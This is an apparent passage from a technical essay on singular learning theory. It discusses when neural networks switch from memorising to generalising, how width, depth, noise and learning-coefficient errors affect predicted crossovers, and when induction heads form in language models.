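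The free energy formula has no discount like $\alpha$, and it performs badly without one, as the balls and urns task shows. With eight ball types, sequences of 128 balls and 256 urns, the memorising solution gives the correct urn a starting weight of 1/256, so its loss over a whole sequence exceeds that of a predictor that knows the urn by at most $\log 256$, or 5.5 nats. The generalising solution's average excess over the same predictor has an exact formula and is about 9.2 nats. The gap between the two solutions is therefore at least 3.7 nats per sequence.

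The one-layer transformer that Wurgaft and colleagues used for this family has about 51,000 parameters at an MLP width of 256. The MLP is the pair of ordinary layers that follows attention, and its width is the number of units between them. Since $\lambda$ is at most half the number of parameters, the complexity gap can't exceed about 25,600. According to the crossover equation, the switch should then happen after 80,000 sequences at the latest, or 1,250 steps at their batch size of 64. But they set aside 2 million steps to observe the switch with 256 urns.

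The bounded terms of the free energy could delay the switch only if they were enormous. The delay more likely occurs because a sequence changes a network under gradient descent far less than it changes the posterior. Wurgaft and colleagues account for this difference with $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, so their formula has the form of a free energy comparison, but they fit its rate to training.

### How well the formula fits

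$\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the only free parameters for each set of 11 training runs. Wurgaft and colleagues chose them to match the networks' predictions at 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$, and held out the rest. They repeated this for 72 settings that differed in MLP width, sequence length and task dimension.

The formula closely matched the networks' predictions. It accounted for 97% of their variance on average in linear regression, agreed with them 92% of the time in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them for balls and urns. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\beta$, the formula penalised complexity much more than the networks did. In three classification settings, Wurgaft and colleagues also had to manually multiply the length of the generalising program by five, because the compressed programs didn't reflect how easily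 the networks memorised a few items.

The formula also predicted that the switching time would grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on balls and urns, with a learning rate that decayed during training. The prediction held well up to 128 urns, but with 256 and 512 urns the networks memorised more slowly than predicted. With a constant learning rate, many networks stopped partway towards the memorising solution, which the formula doesn't allow for. In linear regression, the decaying rate worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak but failed when it took 5,000.

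According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Raventós and colleagues claimed that longer training above the threshold only brings a network closer to the generalising solution. Wurgaft and colleagues' own linear regression networks did get closer to that solution with 256 or 512 tasks, but they approached the memorising solution faster, so their relative position kept moving towards memorising. This suggests that the threshold in a fixed training run depends partly on when the run stops.

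### What a wider MLP does

Wurgaft and colleagues then changed the MLP width and found that wider networks kept memorising up to a larger number of tasks. When they refitted the formula at each width, this shift appeared as a roughly exponential fall in $\beta$ with width. They suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less.

A small change in $\beta$ moves the switch a lot. For illustration, suppose that each urn takes 256 bits to store (eight probabilities of 32 bits), the generalising program takes 2,048 bits, the loss gap per sequence is $9.2-\log D$ nats, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Suppose also that $\gamma$ is such that a network with $\beta=0.5$ switches at 100,000 steps when there are 256 urns.

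| Urns | Loss gap per sequence | Switch at $\beta=0.5$ | Switch at $\beta=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.0 | 8,100 steps | 890 steps |
| 256 | 3.7 | 100,000 steps | 9,000 steps |
| 1,024 | 2.3 | 1.3 million steps | 93,000 steps |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 makes the switch happen about nine to fourteen times earlier. In a run of 100,000 steps, this change raises the threshold from 256 urns to a little over 1,000.

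The direction of the width effect agrees with the slight rise that Carroll and colleagues saw, but the fall in $\beta$ is weaker evidence than the quality of the fit suggests. The formula computes $\Delta L$, $K_M$ and $K_G$ from the ideal solutions, so they can't change with width, and any effect of width on a real network has to show up in the three fitted parameters. If a wide MLP stores the urns more accurately, the true loss gap grows, and this can appear in the fit as a lower $\beta$. In the example, the lower $\beta$ cuts the complexity penalty by a factor of 3.0 at 64 urns and 3.7 at 1,024. A loss gap three to four times larger would have had almost the same effect. The main experiments also used only three widths, 32, 256 and 512, and many falling curves besides an exponential can pass close to three points.

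The result also doesn't show that $\lambda$ falls with width. A compressed program has the same length whatever network runs it, but $\lambda$ can differ between networks. The penalty in the formula also stays constant during training, whereas $\lambda\log n$ grows. Wurgaft and colleagues derive the penalty by adding up the prior probability of all the parameter settings that reproduce a solution exactly. These settings all have the same likelihood, so more data can't favour some over others. The logarithm in the free energy comes from settings that match a solution only approximately, which more data gradually rules out.

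Although the fit is excellent, an $\alpha$ of about 0.1 could approximate a penalty that grows with $\log n$. Near a crossover, $n/\log n$ behaves like a power of $n$ with an exponent of 0.86 at 1,000 examples and 0.91 at 100,000.

### Learning speed instead of complexity

Another possibility is that the switch depends on which solution the network learns faster, and has little to do with which is better in the end, as Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argue in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*. They trained a one-layer transformer on the classification task. Each sequence had 100 labelled items followed by an item to label, which was always a copy of one of the 100. The network memorised the labels when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 item-label pairs, and learned to copy from the context when it had far more. Near the threshold,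 networks with different random starts did one or the other, with little in between.

A limit on how many labels the network can store would be an obvious explanation. To test it, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model in which the MLP can only memorise and the attention head can only copy, and the two add their scores. Two numbers describe the copying part: $s$, how sharply the head focuses on the matching item, and $q$, how strongly the label it finds affects the output. With $C$ items in the context, gradient descent starting from small values gives

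$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{C}\left(e^{s}-c_2\,q\right),\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{C}\,q\,e^{s}.$$

The factor $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on what the MLP has learned. Before any memorising, both are about one half. As the MLP memorises, $c_1$ falls and the copying part learns more slowly, because less error remains to correct. Memorising continues unaffected until copying appears.

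In numerical solutions starting from $q=s=0$, with $c_2$ fixed at one half, copying takes off abruptly once the integral of $c_1$ over training time reaches about $1.4\,C$. If memorising makes $c_1$ decay as $\frac12 e^{-t/T}$, this integral can't exceed $T/2$, so copying never appears when the memorising time $T$ is below about $2.8\,C$. More pairs take longer to memorise, so copying appears only above a threshold number of pairs, even though the MLP could have stored every label given enough time.

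In this account, width matters if it changes the speed of one part more than the other. The copying part of the simple model has only two parameters, so a wider MLP wouldn't speed it up. Song and Ye found that larger transformers memorised faster on modular division, which suggests that a wider MLP would speed up memorising. The threshold should then rise with width, as Wurgaft and colleagues found, even if the loss gap and the complexity gap stay the same.

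Nguyen and Reddy also explain why copying can disappear later. In their transformer, this happened when weight decay was stronger on the attention head than on the MLP. The MLP keeps memorising slowly after copying has taken over, so the network needs copying less and less, and weight decay then removes it. Whether capacity or speed sets the threshold depends on the architecture, and they derive a quantity that distinguishes the two cases.

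### Two thresholds in one network

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports evidence for both explanations in a single two-layer transformer. Each task is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next of ten states depends only on the current one, and each chain has its own table of 100 transition probabilities. The generalising solution uses an induction head that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current state. The memorising solution condenses the sequence into a vector that identifies the chain, which the second-layer MLP turns into predictions.

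With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised without ever learning the induction head. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it generalised first and memorised later. Above roughly 7,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues expect it to generalise without later switching to memorising.

They tested the cause of the lower threshold by interfering with training. First, they slowed the learning of a part that the generalising solution needs, without altering what the network computes, and the threshold roughly doubled. The architecture and data were unchanged, so the loss and learning coefficient of both solutions were too, and a posterior with fixed gaps can't explain the shift. They also told the second MLP which chain had produced each sequence, and the threshold rose tenfold. This result is less conclusive because knowing the chain's identity makes memorising simpler as well as faster.

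The upper threshold is harder to observe, since a network that hasn't memorised yet might still do so. Gibson and colleagues measured how long generalising lasted before the training loss fell below what the generalising solution can reach. This duration grew roughly as $(7{,}000-D)^{-2}$, with $D$ the number of chains. By that law, generalising lasts four times as long at 4,000 chains as at 1,000, and 36 times as long at 6,000. The share of chains that the network memorised gave a similar limit of about 5,000, but both the 7,000 and the 5,000 are extrapolations.

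A finite limit conflicts with the other two formulas. If the memorising solution is unrestricted, the loss gap is positive for every finite $D$, so the crossover equation and the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues both predict a switch to memorising after enough training. If the network can't represent a memorising solution that beats the generalising one, the actual loss gap changes sign, and no amount of data produces a switch.

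To see which parts of the network set the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model that keeps only the memorising mechanism. Its limit grew about exponentially with the length of the vector that identifies the chain, as long as that length was below 100, which is the number of transition probabilities. Removing one of the two hidden layers from the MLP that reads the vector lowered the limit tenfold, but adding a layer to the MLP that builds the vector made almost no difference. So the limit depends on where the extra units or layers go, and the total parameter count would be a poor guide to it. Gibson and colleagues did not repeat these size changes in the full transformer, and the reduced model has no induction head.

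### Separating the accounts

A wider network could memorise more tasks because it has room to store them accurately, because storing them adds less complexity, or because it learns them sooner. The boundary between memorising and generalising moves the same way in all three cases. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring the loss and the learning coefficient of the memorising solution on both sides of the threshold, at several widths. Ordinary training doesn't provide these measurements above the threshold, but the memorising solution has an explicit formula in all these tasks, so one could train a network to imitate its outputs for any number of tasks. Further training on the ordinary data would then let the network settle into a nearby minimum, if there is one.

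The same networks could also undergo the experiment of Gibson and colleagues, with the learning of the generalising solution slowed at each width. The accounts predict different results:

| What width changes | Loss gap above the threshold | Complexity gap as width grows | Effect of slowing the generalising solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | Negative in narrow networks, positive in wide ones | Could go either way | None after long training |
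| Complexity | Positive at every width | Shrinks | None after long training |
| Learning speed | Positive at every width | Need not change | Threshold rises |

Of these, the loss gap takes the least compute to measure, so it should come first. If narrow networks that imitate the memorising solution still have a higher loss than ridge regression or the induction head, capacity explains the width effect at that number of tasks. If their loss is lower, the learning coefficient is worth measuring despite the much longer sampling runs, because it can then help to distinguish complexity from speed as the explanation.

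## Why a predicted crossover can fail as models grow

The crossover equation compares only $n\,\Delta L$ and $\Delta\lambda\log n$. This works only if the omitted terms stay small, the sample is large compared with the model, the measured gaps are accurate, and training reaches the solution where the posterior concentrates. Each condition can hold at one model size and fail at another.

### Copies of a solution

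Two hidden units in the same layer can swap places, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes. Suppose a solution uses $k$ distinct units in a layer of $m$ units and keeps the others switched off. The $k$ units can be arranged in $m!/(m-k)!$ ways, so the solution has that many copies, all with the same loss and the same learning coefficient. Their posterior probabilities add up, which lowers the free energy of the solution by the logarithm of the number of copies, or about $k\log m$ when $k$ is much smaller than $m$.

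This term doesn't depend on $n$, so it is one of the bounded terms in the free energy formula and is left out of the crossover equation. But it does depend on width. Suppose solution A uses 10 units and solution B uses 20. B's advantage from copies is about $10\log m$, so widening the layer from 100 to 1,000 units increases it by about $10\log 10$, or 23 (the exact count gives 24.5). An increase of 23 multiplies the odds of B against A by about ten billion.

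Whether this matters depends on the size of $\Delta\lambda\log n$. In a ReLU network with one input and one output, each unit in use adds 1 to the learning coefficient, because it has three parameters and the rescaling symmetry makes one of them redundant. With ten inputs, each unit adds 5.5. The table compares the two cases for a loss gap of 0.01.

| Inputs | Complexity gap | Crossover without copies | With copies, 100 units | With copies, 1,000 units |
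|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 9,100 | about 3,800 | none: B at every n |
| 10 | 55 | about 60,600 | about 55,700 | about 52,900 |

With one input, $\Delta\lambda\log n$ is 92 at 10,000 examples, which is small enough for the copies to remove the crossover. With ten inputs it is 507, and a tenfold increase in width moves the crossover by only 5%. The copies have even less effect when both solutions use similar numbers of units, and their effect cancels if both solutions use all the units. In the toy model of superposition with six inputs, the pentagon has 144 copies and the hexagon has 120, which changes the difference between their free energies by only 0.18.

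Adding the copy count to a forecast can also make it worse, because other dropped terms depend on width too. Suppose the prior matches the usual random initialisation and gives each outgoing weight a variance of $1/m$. An outgoing weight of 0.5 then lowers the log prior density by $m/8$, which is 12.5 at 100 units and 125 at 1,000. B has ten more such weights, so its extra penalty is far larger than its gain from the copies. The network can reduce the penalty by splitting one unit's contribution among several, but then it no longer uses a fixed number of units. Working out how width affects the bounded terms therefore requires choosing a prior for every width.

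### When the number of parameters grows with the data

Watanabe's formula describes a fixed model and a growing sample. Forecasts about larger models often hold the data fixed while the model grows, or increase both together. Terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows, such as the constant in the ReLU bound, can still be huge in a large model.

An example with an exact answer shows how large. The task is to estimate a list of $d$ numbers whose squares add up to 1, and each example is the whole list with independent noise of variance 1 on every entry. Under a normal prior with variance $1/d$, the model is regular and has $\lambda=d/2$. Averaged over datasets, its free energy exceeds $nL_n(w^*)$ by exactly

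$$\frac d2\log\left(1+\frac nd\right).$$

| Parameters $d$ | $\frac d2\log n$ at 10,000 examples | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 4,605 | 1,199 |
| 100,000 | 460,517 | 4,766 |

The term $\lambda\log n$ is a fair estimate for the smallest model but about a hundred times too large for the biggest. The penalty per parameter here depends on the number of examples per parameter. The random part of the bounded terms also grows with model size. For regular models, Levine gives its limit as a constant minus half of a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom. This limit has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$, or about 22 for 1,000 parameters.

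A crossover can survive in this regime, but at a different sample size. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied a "teacher" network with one hidden layer that generates noisy data. It has $d$ inputs and $K$ hidden units, and $K$ grows in proportion to $d$. The $i$-th hidden unit, or feature, has an outgoing weight $v_i$ proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, so some features matter much more than others. An ideal Bayesian learner knows everything about the teacher except the incoming weights. It can learn feature $i$ only if

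$$\frac nd\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{s^2+E}>c,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise, $E$ is the learner's remaining squared error, and $c$ depends only on the activation function.

The crossover equation gives a similar condition. A feature has about $d$ incoming weights, so the complexity gap is $d/2$. If learning the feature lowers the loss by about $v_i^2/(2s^2)$, the crossover comes where $(n/d)(v_i^2/s^2)=\log n$. Nguyen and Barbier's result has a constant in place of $\log n$, and features not yet learned act as extra noise. If $E$ stays the same, ten times as many inputs raise the threshold tenfold in their result, but by a factor of 12.6 in the crossover equation if $R$ started at 2,000. This error is modest, and a forecast could avoid it by using examples per parameter instead of examples.

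Because of the extra noise, one feature's crossover also depends on which others the learner already has, so comparing two solutions in isolation misses part of the effect. As data accumulate, the learner picks up features one at a time, strongest first. For $\beta$ above 1/2, the number it can learn grows as $(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$ until it reaches $K$, at a sample size proportional to $K^{2\beta}d$. Ignoring constant factors, with $\beta=1$, $d=200$ inputs and $K=100$ hidden units, the weakest feature needs around 2 million examples, and 20,000 examples are enough for only about ten features. A wider teacher adds weaker features that the learner can't pick up from the same data.

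With two hidden layers, the learner learns nothing until $n$ is of the order of the first layer's width times $d$, roughly the number of parameters in that layer. It then learns the first layer and the strongest features of the second in a single jump. A crossover between two solutions that differ only in the second layer would therefore not appear at smaller $n$, whatever their loss gaps.

The jumps also depend on the activation function. Nguyen and Barbier's analysis covers odd functions, such as tanh, and other functions that share one of their mathematical properties. They find no transition for a single feature with ReLU, so a forecast of a sudden switch could be wrong even if its sample size is roughly right.

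Their derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics that they don't prove. Simulations of the posterior agree with the predicted errors, but the simulations started with the learnable features already set to the teacher's values, so they don't test the predicted number of learnable features.

Nguyen and Barbier trained "student" networks of several widths on data from a 100-unit "teacher" network, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Test error fell as student width increased to a critical value, then rose because wider students fitted directions that the data couldn't determine. An ideal learner averages over those directions, so extra units don't raise its error.

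### Noise in the measured loss gap

The posterior depends on the training loss, but the crossover equation uses the expected loss. Suppose that the difference between A's and B's loss on a single example has mean $\Delta L$ and standard deviation $\rho$. Over $n$ examples, the total difference is $n\,\Delta L$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\rho\sqrt n$. Dividing this noise by the slope of the free energy difference at the crossover gives the spread in the crossover sample size between datasets:

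$$\text{spread}\approx\frac{\rho\sqrt{n^*}}{\Delta L\,(1-1/\log n^*)}.$$

When B matches the truth and A is slightly off, with normally distributed noise, $\rho^2$ is about $2\,\Delta L$. The crossover discussed earlier, at 647 examples with a complexity gap of 1 and a loss gap of 0.01, then has a spread of about 430 examples across datasets. If both gaps are ten times larger, the spread falls to about 135, but the switch within one dataset takes only about 50 examples. Each dataset therefore switches abruptly, but the sample size at which it switches varies noticeably from one dataset to another.

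The noise is worse if neither solution matches the truth. A and B may then make mistakes on different examples, and $\rho$ need not shrink as their average losses get closer. With $\rho=0.5$, a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, the total difference at the crossover is 91, with a standard deviation of 48. If the loss gap is 0.001, the crossover moves to about 117,000 examples, where the total difference is 117 and its standard deviation is 171. B would then have the higher training loss on about a quarter of datasets of that size, even though it is better on average. So if a larger model narrows the loss gap, its crossover comes later and is harder to predict.

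Averaging over many datasets reduces this noise and is feasible for toy models. Comparing model sizes on the same data also helps, because examples that happen to favour B at one size will probably favour it at the next.

### Errors in the learning coefficient

Written as a formula, the sampling estimate of Lau and colleagues for a trained solution $w^*$ is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\text{average of }L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)\right),\qquad p(w)\propto e^{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2},$$

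where the average is over samples from $p(w)$, $\beta$ is usually $1/\log n$, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the samples close to $w^*$. The sampler itself is gradient descent on small batches of data, with random noise added at each step.

A direction in which the loss rises as $\frac12hu^2$ at distance $u$ shows how the settings affect the result. It contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

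to the estimate. A steep direction adds one half, as it should, and a flat direction adds nothing. A gently curved direction adds something in between, depending on $n$ and $\gamma$, although its true contribution is also one half.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) estimated $\lambda$ for polynomials fitted to 500 points. A polynomial is a regular model, so $\lambda$ is half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, and lowest for the narrowest range of inputs. Gentle curvature can explain this. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of $x^{20}$ is about $5\times10^{-8}$, so changing the coefficient of $x^{10}$ hardly changes the loss, and that direction looks flat compared with the experiment's $\gamma$ of 1. This is a likelier cause than the paper's suggestion that different coefficients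 can give the same function on a restricted range, because two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical.

The estimate may still be the more useful number. With 500 examples, the posterior can't determine the coefficient of $x^{10}$ either, so that coefficient doesn't yet add a penalty of $\frac12\log n$. But the estimate rises as more data make more directions detectable, so a forecast that treats it as constant will be wrong at other sample sizes.

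Subtracting two noisy estimates loses much of their accuracy, as it did for the polygons, even if neither is biased. Suppose that A and B have estimated coefficients of 100 and 110, each with an independent error of 5%. The errors are 5 and 5.5, and the complexity gap is

$$10\pm\sqrt{5^2+5.5^2}\approx10\pm7.4.$$

If the loss gap is exactly 0.01, the predicted crossover is at about 9,100 examples, but changing the coefficient gap by one standard error moves it to about 1,900 or 17,000. If the errors are normally distributed, there is a 9% chance that the true coefficient gap is negative and no crossover exists. In a larger model with coefficients of 200 and 210 and the same percentage errors, the coefficient gap is $10\pm14.5$, so even its sign is uncertain.

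Errors that both estimates share affect the gap less. In the example, a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors reduces the uncertainty in the gap from 7.4 to 2.4. Lakkapragada's results for linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs suggest that such shared errors are common. The theoretical coefficient at rank $r$ is $r(200-r)/2$, which gives a gap of 850 between ranks 10 and 20. The curve fitted to the estimates gives 745, about 12% less, which would move a crossover by only about 13%. Comparing two solutions in one network with the same sampler settings is therefore safer than comparing networks of different sizes, where the same settings can miss a different share of the gentle directions.

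There are no theoretical values of the learning coefficient for large transformers, so Urdshals and colleagues checked the estimates against compressibility. They used Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes trained on the same text, with copies saved throughout training. They rounded the models' parameters to a coarse grid and recorded how coarse it could get before the loss rose by 0.5. A solution with a low learning coefficient should tolerate coarser rounding, because more of the parameter settings near it work almost as well. Over a large part of training, the number of bits needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an $R^2$ of about 0.98, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

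This supports using the estimates to track how one model changes during training, but it is weaker evidence for the absolute values needed to predict a crossover. According to the leading-order theory, the number of bits per parameter is $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ for a tolerated rise in loss of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ this is at most half a bit, because $\lambda$ can't exceed $d/2$. Any usable grid takes more than that, so the terms the theory drops must account for most of the bits. Other tolerances gave similar results. Urdshals and colleagues say the main limitations are that the estimates are sensitive to sampler settings and likely differ from the true values. A straight line for each model also doesn't show that an estimate of a given size means the same thing in a 70-million-parameter model and a 6.9-billion-parameter one.

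### Training steps in place of examples

A forecast for a trained network often uses the number of examples seen so far as $n$. This assumes that gradient descent moves between solutions when the posterior does. In the toy model of superposition, some runs ended at a solution that never has the lowest free energy, and in transformers that learn from context, how fast each solution develops can determine which one the model learns. Levine notes that Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule, but a rule that approximates the posterior around one solution may still take a very long time to reach another.

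Depth alone can change the time a network needs to start learning by orders of magnitude. In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, Taishi Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) analysed linear networks that start from small random weights of scale $s_0$. Each layer's gradient contains the product of all the other layers, which is tiny at the start, so learning begins slowly. The time the network needs to leave this slow region is constant for one layer, proportional to $\log(1/s_0)$ for two layers, and proportional to $s_0^{-(L-2)}$ for $L\ge3$ layers. At $s_0=0.01$, that is about 5 units of time for two layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four, up to constant factors. All these networks can compute the same functions, so the delay does not come from a difference in achievable loss.

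After the slow start, depth can speed up learning on difficult tasks, where much of the target lies along directions in which the inputs vary little. The loss on these tasks falls as a power of training time, with an exponent that improves with depth. On easy tasks, the exponent doesn't depend on depth. A deeper network can therefore reach a given loss later or earlier than a shallow one, depending on its starting weights, the task and how long it trains.

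The free energy could still be useful for forecasting if it also determined the waiting time between solutions. Lakkapragada tested such a law, modelled on the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction falls exponentially with its energy barrier. In his version, the logarithm of the time a model takes to go from memorising to generalising depends linearly on the change in free energy.

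He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of all pairs, and 168 of the networks grokked. Among those, the time and the free energy change showed the trend he expected, but with a low $R^2$. He then trained 60 toy models of superposition for 4,500 steps each. The slope had the opposite sign, and it reversed when he used a cruder method to detect the transitions. He calls this test inconclusive.

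The modular addition result is weak evidence as well. Lakkapragada defines the free energy change as the value before the transition minus the value after it, yet takes it to be negative, which would mean that free energy rises during grokking, so it is unclear which slope the law predicts. The regression also includes only the runs that grokked, which leaves out the longest waiting times. More fundamentally, the Arrhenius equation uses the height of the barrier between two states, but Lakkapragada had only the difference between their free energies. A solution with much lower free energy can still be hard to reach if a high barrier surrounds it. He lists measuring the barrier as future work. Each test used a single model size, so neither shows how the waiting time changes as models grow.

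### When circuits form in language models

Language models allow a more direct test because researchers can look for the same mechanism in models of many sizes and note when it appears. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this for Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. They tested four simple tasks. In one, the model reads that John and Mary went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to predict "Mary". For models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, they also identified the circuit for each task, which is the smallest set of connected components that reproduces most of the model's performance.

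Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the heads that copy the correct name in the John and Mary task appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Above a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any sooner. On the John and Mary task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than the mid-sized ones, at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

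If the token count plays the role of $n$, this means the crossover barely moves while the model grows more than a hundredfold. The size rule allows this when both gaps stay fixed or change by the same factor. Both gaps could stay about the same if larger models contain a copy of the small model's circuit. But Tigges and colleagues found that larger models used more components for the same task, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, so the circuits weren't exact copies. The overall algorithm for the John and Mary task was still similar across sizes.

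The timing of induction heads is also known only roughly. Pythia's batches contain about 2.1 million tokens, and the next saved models after step 512 are from steps 1,000 and 2,000, so consecutive measurements fall at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. A shift in timing of less than a factor of two could go unnoticed, but the measurements still rule out a crossover point that grows in proportion to parameter count. Tigges and colleagues note that they studied one family of models and tasks simple enough for small models, and that harder tasks might show other trends.

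Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the timing more finely. They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters with many batch sizes and context sizes (the number of tokens in each training sequence), and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. Model size was the only factor that had no significant effect on when induction heads began to form. With batch size $B$ and context size $C$, the number of tokens at that point was about

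$$N\approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986.

The agreement across model sizes fits a fixed crossover, but the dependence on batch size doesn't. The posterior depends only on which examples the network has seen, so how they are batched shouldn't matter. For contexts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives the point at which the heads form as about 46 million tokens (2,800 steps) at a batch size of 16 and about 407 million tokens (780 steps) at a batch size of 512. A forecast in tokens could therefore be wrong by a factor of nine because of batch size, which doesn't appear in the free energy.

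The loss gap may still determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on artificial text in which they controlled how often an earlier token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. When both were low, no induction heads formed within a billion tokens. Copying from context lowers the loss very little on such text, so the crossover equation would also predict a late switch. But the smaller reduction in loss could equally explain the result by slowing gradient descent.

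Loss may be a better measure of training progress than tokens or steps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Models with the same pretraining loss performed alike on 12 tasks, regardless of size and token count. On four of those tasks, all the models were close to random guessing, so the agreement there means little. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that the learning curves of models of different sizes largely overlap when plotted against loss on held-out text. It also finds that smaller models were still improving on tokens where a 175-billion-parameter model had stopped improving after a tenth of its training.

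If each stage of training arrives at a particular loss, a larger model would reach it after fewer tokens, because its loss falls faster. Abilities that appear early, while models of all sizes still have similar losses, would then show the constant timing that Tigges and colleagues found, and later abilities would appear sooner in larger models. But models that perform equally well at the same loss may still use different algorithms, and if they do, the gaps measured in a small model don't apply to a large one.
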